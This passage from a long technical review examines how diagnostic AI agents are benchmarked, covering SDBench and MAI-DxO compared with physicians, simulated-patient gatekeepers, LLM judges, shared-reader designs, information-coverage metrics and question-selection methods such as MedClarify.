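Nori and colleagues found this example while reading cases in which the two agents disagreed. They thought o3 alone tended to stick to its first impression and order reasonable but not very informative tests, while MAI-DxO more often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and changed course. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading selected cases. The comparison switches on all five roles at once, so it can't show whether Dr. Challenger mattered more than Dr. Hypothesis, or whether either mattered more than a longer prompt.

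Comparing the modes comes closer to separating the abilities. The difference in accuracy between instant answer and question only should show how much the interview adds, and the difference between question only and the unconstrained mode should show how much the tests add. The preprint plots both restricted modes on a graph of accuracy against cost, but its text doesn't state their accuracy and concentrates on the modes that can order tests. As a result, the most widely quoted scores in this field come from agents that could order tests such as biopsies.

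Even exact figures would need careful interpretation, because agents on SDBench can get test results just by asking questions. In a published transcript, MAI-DxO asks a 63-year-old woman with two months of shortness of breath whether she has had any scans recently. The gatekeeper replies with detailed findings from two CT scans and an MRI, including thickened tissue around both kidneys and the aorta. Few patients could report their scans in such detail, and the agent was not charged extra for the information.

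Among models without the panel, accuracy and cost rose together. Those that ordered few tests were right in 30–50% of cases, while the best performers reached 70–79% at $4,000 to $7,900 per case. Nori and colleagues take this as evidence that gathering information still matters for the most advanced models. They suggest that weaker models generated fewer possible diagnoses and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed or excluded the right one. If so, an incomplete differential would explain their apparent premature stopping. But the models that ordered more tests were often better at reasoning too, and might have scored higher even with the same evidence.

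### The comparison with physicians

The 19.9% in the table comes from 21 physicians in the US and the UK, with a median of 12 years of experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They questioned the same gatekeeper by text chat, with no limit on time or tests, and spent about 12 minutes on a case. On average they asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests. The best physician was right 41% of the time.

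The gap between the AI agents and the physicians is slightly larger than the table shows, because the agents tended to do better on the 56 recent cases than on the full set. The unconstrained version of MAI-DxO scored 83.9% on those cases, or 47 out of 56. With so few cases, the margin of error is roughly ten points either way, but the physicians' average is far below that range.

MAI-DxO could also send up to five questions or three tests at once, whereas the physicians made one request at a time. When Nori and colleagues restricted MAI-DxO to one request at a time, its accuracy stayed at 83.9% and its average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991. The cost probably fell because an agent that sees each result before ordering the next test can skip some tests.

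The more serious objection is that the physicians had to work without colleagues or reference tools. They could not use search engines, textbooks or language models, because the original cases are online and a search might have revealed the answer. In practice, a family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would normally refer the patient to a specialist, who would order the decisive tests. Generalists working alone from memory are therefore a weak baseline for what a health system can diagnose, though a reasonable one for what a single doctor knows.

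The journal *Science* published a newer version of the study on October 22, 2026, accompanied by Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The new version addresses part of this objection because the physicians could now use textbooks and the internet, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives results with and without these resources, and on a second set of more typical emergency cases.

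| | 2025 preprint | 2026 version in *Science* |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, hard cases | 81.9% (85.5% as an ensemble) | 83% |
| Cost-conscious MAI-DxO, hard cases | 79.9% | 81% |
| Physicians without references, hard cases | 19.9% | 22% |
| Physicians with references, hard cases | | 36% |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | | 80% |
| Physicians, emergency cases | | 47% |

The physicians' accuracy rose by 14 points when they could use references, which suggests that the first comparison partly measured memory. Internet access also brought back the risk that a physician would find the published case, but that would only have raised the physicians' score, and MAI-DxO still led by 47 points.

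MAI-DxO leads the physicians by 33 points on the emergency cases. These cases come from what Reuters describes as a major database of emergency room admissions, so they are closer to ordinary practice. The gap is smaller than on the other case set mainly because the physicians did better. This result makes it less likely that MAI-DxO is only good at medical puzzles. It doesn't show whether the gap would keep shrinking in an ordinary clinic, because the two case sets differ in more ways than difficulty.

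The AI's own scores are harder to compare between versions, because a change from 81.9% to 83% could come from a different underlying model, a different mode or chance. Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, argues that the gains come mostly from the underlying language models, not the orchestration. Yesil gives no figures for this, but the preprint's results suggest the same for accuracy, since o3 alone reached 78.6%.

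The comparison is still with individual generalists, not specialists working together on hard cases, as Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) also points out. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients talk to MAI-DxO and physicians assess the same patients independently. It has not given a start date, according to EconoTimes.

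### A gatekeeper that invents findings

All these scores depend on the gatekeeper's replies, many of which have no basis in the published case. Physicians and models in the pilot studies often asked for details the journal hadn't printed. The gatekeeper makes up findings to fill these gaps and doesn't mark them as invented.

The transcript of the 63-year-old woman's case shows how much synthetic replies can affect the diagnosis. Labels added for readers mark ten of the first 18 replies as synthetic. After three rounds of questions, MAI-DxO's leading diagnosis is IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that causes swelling and scarring in various organs. It orders a blood test for the antibody IgG4. The gatekeeper invents a normal result, and the disease drops from first to third on the list. Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain white blood cells build up in the tissues,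 moves to first, and MAI-DxO orders a biopsy to look for it.

The gatekeeper's invented test result redirected the work-up. The real test might have given the same result, but the gatekeeper had access to the final diagnosis when it generated the number, and a language model in that position will probably produce values typical of the true disease. Some real patients have a normal result where the textbook predicts a high one, so an agent tested only on textbook values may appear better at interpreting tests than it is.

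Nori and colleagues checked the gatekeeper by asking physicians to review 508 of its replies, real and synthetic. The reviewers looked for hints about the diagnosis, interpretations, results that nobody had ordered, and decisive findings revealed too early. They flagged eight replies (1.6%) and agreed after discussion that none had leaked the diagnosis.

This is a good result for single replies, but errors add up over an interview. The physicians made about 14 requests per case. If each reply had an independent 1.6% chance of a problem, about one interview in five would contain at least one. Finding no leaks in 508 replies is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 0.6%, which would affect around 8% of interviews of that length, though the actual rate may well be zero. The review also wasn't designed to catch overly tidy values, because a reviewer looking for leaks has no reason to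 flag a result that fits the disease perfectly.

### Patients who answer like a medical record

The gatekeeper is also an unusually good informant. It answers questions about history in clinical language, so the woman in the transcript "denies" a long list of symptoms and gives the dose and approximate start date of each drug she takes. Nori and colleagues chose this deliberately, describing the gatekeeper as an oracle about the patient and leaving aside conversational qualities such as empathy, which the AMIE study examined.

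An agent therefore needs no skill at getting a clear answer. The woman with a blood clot in the earlier example said that her legs always ached by the evening, and the agent had to follow up. The SDBench gatekeeper would have reported a swollen left calf. SDBench scores measure whether the agent knows what to ask, but barely test whether it can phrase a question that a worried person will understand, or notice that a reply didn't answer the question.

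*MAQuE* (2025) tests agents on 3,000 simulated patients who differ in how they speak, what they understand and how they feel, including some who volunteer very little. It scores the final diagnosis, the quality and efficiency of the questioning, and the patient's experience of it. Diagnostic accuracy depended heavily on how the patient behaved. An agent tested on cooperative patients would therefore probably score lower with reticent ones, and the ranking of agents might also change.

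Making simulated patients more difficult doesn't necessarily make them more realistic. Designers choose how often the patients forget things, misunderstand questions or withhold information, and an agent can do badly because a simulated patient is confused in a way that real people rarely are. Only a comparison with real patients' answers can show whether the simulated ones are realistic. A review like the one for SDBench can show that a program follows its rules, but not whether real patients answer that way.

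### An automated judge

SDBench uses o3 as its judge and gives it the full case file and a scoring guide written by physicians. The judge considers the name of the disease, its cause, the part of the body affected and how specific the diagnosis is. A diagnosis in the right general category but with the wrong cause scores three out of five and counts as an error. The same applies to a correct diagnosis with an unrelated one added, which discourages agents from hedging.

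To test the judge, physicians at Microsoft independently graded 56 diagnoses from the most accurate version of MAI-DxO and 56 from the physicians in the study. Nori and colleagues report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of diagnoses on which the two graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each marks a diagnosis correct. Kappa is one for perfect agreement and zero for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.70 for MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 0.87 for the physicians'.

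Kappa is lower for MAI-DxO's diagnoses mostly because of how the formula corrects for chance agreement. The judge and the graders disagreed on only five of the 112 diagnoses. In one set of counts that fits the reported values, the graders accept 52 of MAI-DxO's 56 diagnoses and the judge accepts 49 of those 52. They would then agree on 53 of the 56, or 95%. Because both accept nearly all the diagnoses, they would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is (0.946 − 0.821) / (1 − 0.821) = 0.70. For the physicians' diagnoses, most of which were wrong, two disagreements would give a kappa of 0.87.

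The judge was stricter than the graders in four of their five disagreements. This gives some reassurance that o3 does not grade leniently when the diagnoses come from a system that itself runs on o3. If anything, the check suggests that the published accuracy is slightly too low. The judge is easily reliable enough to support the 60-point gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians. It less clearly supports the 3.3-point gap between MAI-DxO and o3 alone, because the judge and the graders disagreed on 4.5% of diagnoses. Mistakes that affect both agents equally would cancel out, but the check did not include diagnoses from o3 alone.

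### Cases the model may have seen

A model trained on a case might recall the diagnosis from the opening sentences and score well despite a poor interview. The journal keeps its cases behind a paywall, but they could still be in the training data.

Nori and colleagues kept the 56 cases from 2024 and 2025 hidden from the development team until the design was final. Most were published after the models' training data ended. If memory had produced the high scores, accuracy should have dropped on the new cases, but it did not. They also ran MAI-DxO on the case of the 63-year-old woman on the day the journal published it. This is fairly strong evidence that o3 wasn't simply remembering the answers.

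This protection lasts only until a model is trained on the cases. The *Science* version also has 304 hard cases. If they are the same ones, a model trained in 2026 could have seen all of them, including those that were new to o3, so anyone testing a current model on the benchmark would need fresh cases to repeat the check. Inventing a finding when a case lacks a detail doesn't protect against memorisation either, because the opening and the diagnosis stay the same.

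### Nobody is healthy

The original SDBench includes no cases of healthy people or harmless conditions, and most of its cases are unusual. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not measure how often MAI-DxO finds a disease that isn't there. Without such cases, the benchmark doesn't penalize an agent for always suspecting a serious disease.

Suppose an agent correctly identifies a serious disease in 90% of the people who have one, and wrongly reports a serious disease in 10% of the people who don't. It would score 90% on a benchmark where everyone is seriously ill. If it interviewed 1,000 people at a clinic where 2% have a serious disease, it would correctly identify 18 of those 20 cases, but it would also raise false alarms for 98 of the other 980 people. Only 18 of its 116 alarms, or about 16%, would be correct.

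The stopping rule is affected too, because a puzzling case from a medical journal nearly always has something left to find, so an agent gains by continuing to test. In a clinic, many patients need only a few questions and some reassurance. An agent tuned on SDBench could learn to keep going when a good doctor would stop, without lowering its score. The emergency cases in the newer version should reduce this problem, but emergency admissions may still include few people with nothing seriously wrong.

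The bill only partly protects against excessive testing. It includes money but not pain, risk or waiting time, which Nori and colleagues say a practical agent would also have to consider. A biopsy and a scan of the same price count equally, although most patients would much rather have the scan.

### What can be concluded from the final score

End-to-end scores are most useful for comparing whole systems under the same rules. If two agents question the same gatekeeper about the same cases, many of its faults affect both agents, so a large difference in accuracy is likely to be real. By this comparison, MAI-DxO was much better than generalists working alone at solving difficult written cases, and it was more accurate with o3 than o3 was alone, at a lower cost. A hospital can learn much less from an 83% accuracy score about how many of its own patients such a system would diagnose correctly,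 because its patients differ from the test cases and don't answer questions the way a gatekeeper with a case file does.

The final score is also a poor guide to what a developer should improve. MAI-DxO solved the hand sanitizer case and o3 alone did not, but o3 never received the patient's answer to MAI-DxO's question, so we can't tell whether the question made the difference. Given MAI-DxO's history, o3 might have made the right diagnosis, which would mean that its interview strategy caused the error. Or it might still have attributed the symptoms to the antibiotic, in which case a better question would not have helped. To find out, a researcher would have to give one agent the history that the other obtained.

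## Tests that separate the history obtained from the diagnosis made

To tell whether wrong diagnoses come from poor questions or poor reasoning, researchers usually have the same model, the diagnostic reader, make a diagnosis from each agent's finished interview.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose agents A and B interview the same simulated patients. Each agent then diagnoses every patient twice, once from its own history and once from the other agent's. These accuracy scores are invented:

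| | Agent A reads | Agent B reads |
|---|---|---|
| A's history | 70% | 55% |
| B's history | 78% | 62% |

Histories taken by B lead to more correct diagnoses than those taken by A, by eight percentage points when A makes the diagnosis and seven when B does. An ordinary benchmark would still rank A higher, at 70% to B's 62%, but only because A is much better at diagnosing from a history. The best system would have B ask the questions and A make the diagnosis.

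Testing every combination of history and reader for eight agents would take 64 combinations, while using one shared reader takes only eight. A shared reader is enough if the same histories lead to higher accuracy with every reader, as they do here. If B had scored 50% on its own histories instead of 62%, reader B would do better with A's histories and reader A with B's, and a test with one reader would not show this.

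### One reader for every agent

In *The Dialogue That Heals*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on MAQuE, the benchmark with 3,000 varied patients, and had GPT-5 make the diagnosis from every agent's interview of up to ten rounds. They also tested GPT-5 without any interview. It diagnosed 40.4% of cases correctly when given only the main complaint, and 85.2% when given the full patient profile.

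GPT-5 diagnosed 58.4% of cases correctly using interviews by Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, but it would have got most of those cases right from the complaint alone. The interviews closed 40% of the gap between its score with only the complaint and its score with the full profile. Interviews by GPT-4o raised GPT-5's score to 69.2%, which closed 64% of the gap.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the choice of reader changes such comparisons. MedDDC-Eval has 170 Chinese-language cases, 100 from hospital records and 70 from online consultations. The reader is a frozen copy of DeepSeek-V3, which means that the model, its prompt and its settings are the same for every agent. The benchmark gives three scores:

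- The diagnosis score (D) compares the reader's diagnoses with the reference diagnoses.
- The trajectory score (T) compares the agent's questions with a list of questions that medical annotators considered most important for the case, typically about eight.
- The efficiency score (E) is higher if the agent asks the listed questions early and wastes few turns.

D and T are F1 scores, which count both omissions and unnecessary items:

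F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of matches, FP the number of the reader's diagnoses (or the agent's questions) that match nothing on the reference list, and FN the number of reference items left unmatched. A language model proposes possible matches, and an ordinary program then pairs the items so that each counts only once. For example, a patient has a pulmonary embolism and a clot in the leg, and the reader lists "pulmonary embolism", "blood clot in the lung" and "pneumonia". The two names for the embolism earn one match between them, so F1 is 2 / (2 + 2 + 1) = 0.4. The overall score is

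Total = 0.5 × D + 0.4 × T + 0.1 × E.

Zhang and colleagues then had DeepSeek-V3 make diagnoses from the finished histories of eight agents and compared its diagnoses with the agents' own. From the same histories, DeepSeek-V3 scored 2.2 to 19.0 points higher on diagnosis than the agents did. Switching to DeepSeek-V3 also reversed the order of 5 of the 28 pairs of agents on the hospital cases and 10 of the 28 on the online ones.

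One of these reversals closely resembles the invented example. When each model made its own diagnoses on the online cases, GPT-5.4 scored 30.9 and Llama-3-70B-UltraMedical, an older medical model, scored 20.8. When DeepSeek-V3 made the diagnoses from their histories instead, GPT-5.4 scored 35.5 and UltraMedical scored 39.5. Other reversals are weaker evidence. For example, GPT-5.4 and another medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1, swapped places on the hospital cases, but their original scores differed by only 0.2 points.

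Surprisingly, every agent scored higher with DeepSeek-V3 as the reader, even GPT-5.4, a much newer model. One possible reason is that DeepSeek-V3 also extracts the diagnoses and proposes the matches, and it may propose a match more readily when a disease is named the way it would name it. This would raise scores in the shared-reader test without necessarily changing which histories score highest.

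### One history for every reader

Researchers can also give the same history to different readers. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Seven models interviewed a simulated patient and ordered tests in up to 50 turns. Accuracy ranged from 21.9% to 54.4%, including partly correct diagnoses, which identify the right type of disease but not the exact one. The best model, GLM 5.3 Flash, was fully correct in 36.6% of cases.

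Ravenda and colleagues then removed GLM's final diagnosis from its interviews and gave the interviews to the other six models, formatted as if each model had conducted them itself. The difference between the best and worst models shrank from 32.5 points to 11.4. Llama 4 Scout doubled its accuracy, from 23.6% to 48.0%. GPT-6 Luna went from 47.4% to 56.3%, slightly above GLM's own score, so its lower original score came from its interviews and choice of tests.

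Some of these gains may have come from something other than better evidence. The transcripts included GLM's written interpretations of scans and other images, which would help a model that reads images poorly. GLM's questions may also have hinted at a diagnosis. Questions about recent surgery and then a swollen calf suggest a blood clot, and a reader can pick up the idea even if the patient's answers are vague. The same problem affects any test in which the reader sees the questions.

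Even with GLM's interviews, all the models did worse than when they received the full case, GPT-6 Luna by 27.6 points. Ravenda and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to evidence that GLM never obtained, though some of it may again be due to the format.

*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested all four combinations of two interviewers and two diagnosers on 53 simulated psychiatric patients. The interviewers were a basic one and PsyCIRA, which can take notes and consult expert-written guidance. The diagnosers were a basic one and PsyDARA, which must set out the evidence for and against each disorder before it answers. Both diagnosers read the same transcripts. The table shows how often each combination ranked the correct disorder first.

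| Underlying model | Both basic | Only PsyDARA | Only PsyCIRA | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.6% | 75.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.3% | 71.7% | 64.2% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64.2% | 67.9% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.2% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 75.5% |

Three of the models gained most from better interviews, while GPT-5.6 Luna gained more from the new diagnoser. Luna was running without its built-in reasoning, so it may have benefited from having to write its reasoning down. Each patient accounts for 1.9 points, so Terra's gain from PsyCIRA represents only five patients. Mohammadi and colleagues also used these patients while developing the system. On 81 new patients, they compared only the complete systems, and the new system led 60.5% to 51.9%.

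### Information coverage

A shared reader shows which history is more useful but not what is missing from it. Information coverage measures the history directly. In EviMed, the benchmark from *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Long and colleagues split each case into single facts, such as "fever for three days". If E is the set of relevant facts in the case and Ê the set the agent brought to light, then

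information coverage = |Ê ∩ E| / |E|.

Coverage is the share of a case's facts that an agent uncovers, so finding 12 of 30 facts gives 40%. EviMed contains 1,000 cases, 200 from each of five sources, which range from exam questions to rare diseases. Long and colleagues tested ten models on it with a limit of 16 turns. Success fell by about 20 percentage points on average when the models had to gather the facts themselves. The drop was larger on difficult cases: GPT-5's success rate fell from 97.5% to 78% on the exam cases and from 75% to 37% on the rare diseases.

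Averaging the published results over the five sources shows how loosely coverage and success are connected:

| Model | Success with the full case | Success in the interview | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.0% | 56.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.9% | 40.7% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.8% | 46.5% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.1% | 32.2% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5% | 22.3% | 50.1% |

GPT-5 made the most correct diagnoses although it found fewer facts than either Qwen model. The large and small Qwen models found about the same share of the facts, but the large one diagnosed more patients correctly. Long and colleagues conclude that making these models bigger mainly improved their reasoning. The share of facts found also appears to matter. GPT-5-mini diagnosed more accurately than DeepSeek-V3.2 when given the full case, but less accurately after interviews, in which it found fewer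 facts.

Long and colleagues also used one model to collect facts and another to diagnose, within their questioning method REFINE. However, the diagnosing model requested missing information from the first, so this experiment does not cleanly separate skill at collecting facts from skill at diagnosis.

In MedDDC-Eval, how well an interview followed the list of important questions only weakly predicts whether the reader will get the diagnosis right. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation between the trajectory and diagnosis scores of 0.147 on the hospital cases and 0.101 on the online ones, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in diagnosis scores that differences in trajectory scores account for, which is about 2% and 1%.

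This doesn't mean that questions hardly matter. The annotators also listed questions relevant to treatment, and asking about a drug allergy, for example, rarely helps with a diagnosis. Most cases have only one or two reference diagnoses, so the diagnosis score for a single case is crude. Some diseases also take many more answers to identify than others, but comparing several interviews of the same patient would control for this. The correlations between the eight agents' average scores are higher, at 0.566 and 0.303, but eight agents are too few for a precise estimate.

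An earlier study, *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (2024), also found no strict relationship between coverage and diagnosis. The link was closer for stronger models such as GPT-4, perhaps because a model has to interpret additional facts correctly to benefit from them.

### Scoring each question

Coverage at the end of an interview gives no indication of which questions were useful. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedConsultBench*, therefore score the interview turn by turn. They define a set of up to 12 necessary facts for each diagnosis and use 35,792 real online consultations to work out which types of question doctors usually ask, and in what order. Five of their main measures concern the interview:

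- **Completion** is the share of necessary facts the agent obtains, multiplied by 20 and divided by the number of turns it takes.
- **Redundancy** is the weight of the unnecessary facts it collects relative to the necessary ones. Warning signs such as chest pain have three times the weight of minor symptoms.
- **Information gain** is the average fall in uncertainty per turn. A separate small language model estimates the probability of each diagnosis after every answer.
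- **Next-question match** is how often the agent asks a type of question that doctors would be likely to ask at that point.
- **Order violations** are cases where the agent reverses the usual order of two questions. A pair counts only if doctors kept to that order in at least 80% of the consultations that included both.

The completion score can reward an agent for stopping too early. An agent that obtains every necessary fact in ten turns scores 1 × 20/10 = 2, while one that obtains a quarter of them in two turns scores 0.25 × 20/2 = 2.5.

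Information gain has a different flaw. Qiao and colleagues score any increase in uncertainty as zero to avoid penalising exploration. In the earlier example, the "yes" to the swollen-leg question raised the entropy, so the most important answer in that interview would score zero.

Gemini 3 Pro did best overall of the 19 models tested, but its redundancy was 0.83, compared with 0.033 for real consultations. The comparison favours the doctors because Qiao and colleagues derived the necessary facts partly from past cases, and the expected questions from doctors' conversations. An agent that took a different but equally sensible approach would score worse on these measures.

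A secondary measure helps separate questioning from interpretation within a single interview. It counts the turns between when the agent has all the facts it needs for a diagnosis and when it gives that diagnosis a probability above 15%. If the agent has the facts early but takes six more turns to consider the right disease, better questions would not have helped much.

Such measures can reveal differences that accuracy does not. In *DIPSY* (2026), a benchmark for psychiatric interviews, models with similar diagnostic accuracy interviewed quite differently. Llama 3.3 70B formed reasonable hypotheses but was the worst at turning them into useful questions, and its interviews were the longest, at about 19 turns.

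### Training on the diagnosis and trajectory scores

If these scores identify real weaknesses, training an agent to improve them should produce better histories. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the model Qwen3-32B and 912 separate cases. The model interviewed each simulated patient eight times. An automatic reward scored each interview on the diagnosis it supported, the important questions it covered, and other factors such as repetition and length. Training then made the model more likely to behave as it had in the higher-scoring interviews.

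| | Diagnosis | Trajectory | Efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital cases, before training | 33.1 | 48.1 | 80.2 | 43.8 |
| Hospital cases, after training | 44.6 | 57.2 | 82.9 | 53.4 |
| Online cases, before training | 39.8 | 44.7 | 78.0 | 45.6 |
| Online cases, after training | 41.8 | 52.6 | 82.4 | 50.2 |

On the hospital cases, the trained model's histories were clearly more useful to the reader. On the online cases, the model asked more of the listed questions, but the reader's diagnostic score rose by two points (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 5.8), so there may have been no improvement. When the model made its own diagnoses on these cases, its score rose by 6.9 points. An evaluation without a shared reader would therefore have suggested a much larger improvement in the model's interviews.

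Removing either the diagnosis or the trajectory part of the reward lowered the total score on both sets of cases. Without the diagnosis part, efficiency on the hospital cases rose to 90.8 while the other two scores fell, so efficiency alone is a poor target. Without either part, the diagnosis score on the online cases was lower than before training. These results come from one training setup, so another run might give somewhat different numbers.

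### Scoring a ranked list

Top-k accuracy treats every position within the first k as equally good. Mean reciprocal rank gives more credit for a higher position. If rᵢ is the position of the correct diagnosis in case i, then for N cases

MRR = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1/rᵢ,

and a case counts as zero if the diagnosis is missing from the list. First place earns 1, second place 0.5 and third place about 0.33. With the basic interviewer and diagnoser, GPT-5.6 Terra had an MRR of 0.764 in Mohammadi and colleagues' study. This fits 39 patients with the correct disorder in first place, three with it in second place and 11 without it: (39 + 3 × 0.5) / 53 = 0.764.

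MRR depends only on the rank of the correct diagnosis. Each patient in DDXPlus also has a reference differential, a list of the diseases that are reasonable to consider given the evidence. The benchmark's differential F1 compares the agent's whole list with this one. If the reference list has four diseases and the agent names only the correct one, the agent scores 1 on top-1 accuracy and MRR, but its differential F1 is 2 / (2 + 0 + 3) = 0.4. This measure suits an agent that is meant to show a doctor the remaining possibilities, but it depends on the reference list being right.

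None of these measures accounts for how dangerous a disease is. Qiao and colleagues weight each of the patient's diagnoses by its severity and by how common it is among people with those symptoms, then give less credit for diagnoses the agent ranks lower. A critical disease has a severity weight of 0.9 and a minor one 0.3. But because the score multiplies severity by frequency, a minor condition that explains 60% of such complaints gets twice the weight of a critical one that explains 10%. If a patient has both, an agent can score higher by ranking the minor condition first.

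### Objections to these measures

Irrelevant questions can raise coverage. Long and colleagues split the whole case file into facts, including those that have no bearing on the diagnosis, so an agent that works through a standard checklist could score higher than one that asks four decisive questions. Still, successful interviews had higher coverage than failed ones on the two hardest sources. That could be partly because some cases are easier both to investigate and to diagnose, but it suggests that low coverage is at least a useful warning sign.

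MedDDC-Eval deals with this by keeping only the most important questions and lowering the trajectory score when the agent asks others. This also penalizes sensible questions that the annotators left out. Someone investigating a possible embolism might ask about long flights, cancer or previous clots, and a short list may not include all of these. Qiao and colleagues' simulated patient is stricter, because it deflects any question that doesn't fit one of 100 types learned from real consultations. Long and colleagues acknowledge that different sets of facts can support the same diagnosis and that experts may disagree about which are necessary.

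The lists are best used together with a shared reader, which does not check whether the agent asked the expected questions. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, a patient with symptoms resembling jaundice, training raised the diagnosis score by 43.3 points while the trajectory score fell by 1.2. Judging that interview by the list alone would have missed the improvement. In a case of abdominal pain, the trajectory score rose by 22.5 points with almost no change in the diagnosis score. The additional questions may still have helped with treatment or with ruling out an emergency, but they did not help the reader name the disease.

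A shared reader has its own bias because it may do better with histories written in a particular style. It may also lack the knowledge to use an unusual finding that the interviewer deliberately looked for. Zhang and colleagues checked for this bias by having both Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4 read the same histories. The trained model kept the highest total score on both sets of cases, but it led GPT-5.4 by only 0.44 points on the online cases when GPT-5.4 was also the reader.

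This check is weaker than it looks because half of the total score comes from trajectory and efficiency, which don't change with the reader. Subtracting them from the published totals gives the diagnosis scores. With GPT-5.4 as the reader, the trained model's histories of the online cases score about 31.0, compared with 30.9 for GPT-5.4's own histories and 32.2 for UltraMedical's, so the trained model's are no longer the most useful for diagnosis. On the hospital cases, training still improves the diagnosis score by about seven points with this reader, so that result doesn't depend on DeepSeek-V3.

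Using several readers from different companies would therefore make rankings more trustworthy, especially when agents' scores are close. Developers also need to test the complete system, because an agent may be good at collecting exactly the evidence it can use. Because all these agents ended their own interviews, even a perfect reader could not separate the effect of the questions they chose from the effect of when they stopped.

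## Experiments comparing ways of choosing questions

A fair comparison of interview strategies changes only how the agent picks its questions, and holds fixed other factors such as the patients, the number of questions and the model that makes the diagnosis. Few experiments do this. Agents with a new strategy often also ask more questions or get extra help with the diagnosis, and either could explain a rise in accuracy.

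### Learning from a closed list

Before language models, question-asking agents usually worked from a fixed list of symptoms and diseases. The DDXPlus dataset, released in 2022, has about 1.3 million synthetic patients, each with one of 49 diseases and a set of coded symptoms and risk factors. The agent picks an item such as "fever", and a program looks up the patient's answer.

Developers trained many of these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. Typically, an agent received a reward for a correct diagnosis and a small penalty for each question. It learned during training which questions led to more reward, so it didn't have to calculate the value of each one during the interview.

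However, such an agent cannot ask about a symptom that isn't on the list or diagnose a disease outside the 49 covered. The DDXPlus patients also come from a single knowledge base, so, as with Gorry's generator, a high score can't show whether that knowledge base is correct. Researchers still use DDXPlus, but now often as a source of cases for language models that write their own questions.

### Getting probabilities from a language model

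Calculating a question's expected information gain requires probabilities, and no table has them for every question a language model might ask. In BED-LLM (Choudhury et al., 2025), the model supplies them itself. It lists possible solutions and drops those that contradict the conversation so far. For each remaining solution, it estimates how likely each reply to a candidate question would be. The agent then uses the usual formula to calculate each question's expected information gain and asks the question with the highest value.

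Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, tested BED-LLM on the game Twenty Questions with a small model, Gemma-4-E4B. BED-LLM did only slightly better than the same model reasoning without it, and in some categories it did worse than the model without any reasoning. A game took almost 40 minutes. Kriz and colleagues suspect that the model's probability estimates were too poor for BED-LLM to help. A stronger model might produce better estimates.

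Uncertainty of Thoughts, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2024, plans further ahead than BED-LLM, which looks only one question ahead. The model generates possible answers to each candidate question, then the questions it could ask next, and so on. It asks the question whose branches reduce uncertainty most. This avoids the short-sightedness of Gorry's program but takes much more computation.

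### MedClarify

Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, apply information gain to medical interviews. Their agent runs on an existing language model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and repeats these steps:

1. The model lists five possible diagnoses and gives each a confidence score between 0.1 and 1.
2. It writes four questions, each meant to count against the leading diagnosis and support one of the others. A fifth question looks for diseases that aren't on the list.
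3. For each question, the model writes a new list as if the patient had said yes, and another as if the patient had said no.
4. The agent scores the five questions and asks the best one.
5. After the reply, it combines the new evidence with its earlier probabilities using Bayes' rule.

It stops after ten questions, or sooner if the leading diagnosis passes 97% or leads the next one by more than 85 points.

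The information gain in step 4 is

IG(q) = H(D) − ½ × H(D | yes) − ½ × H(D | no).

This formula treats "yes" and "no" as equally likely, which they rarely are. In the earlier example with a breathless patient, only 10.5% of patients would report a swollen leg, and the leg question gained 0.130 bits. With equal weights, its gain falls to 0.036 bits, while the fever question stays at about 0.137. The formula therefore undervalues questions about uncommon but informative symptoms, because a "yes" raises uncertainty and now counts for half of the result.

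Two other terms in the final score may partly make up for this. Information gain has a weight of 0.5. The second term, with a weight of 0.35, favours questions whose "yes" and "no" answers point to very different diseases, judged by their chapters in the International Classification of Diseases (pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, for example, are in different chapters). The last term, with a weight of 0.15, favours questions that keep a broad range of diseases under consideration, so that the agent doesn't settle on a diagnosis too early.

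Wong and colleagues tested MedClarify on 469 cases from three sources. In the hardest version, they masked everything except the patient's demographics and main symptom, and a simulated patient with the full case answered the questions. The naive baseline also had a list of possible diagnoses, but its prompt was simply to write one short question that would help rule them out. The table shows top-1 accuracy with Llama 3.3 70B.

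| | NEJM Image Challenge | MediQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked case, no questions | 8.7% | 26.0% | 15.2% |
| Masked case, naive questions | 28.0% | 41.2% | 44.3% |
| Masked case, MedClarify | 36.1% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Full case, no questions | 36.8% | 50.4% | 49.9% |

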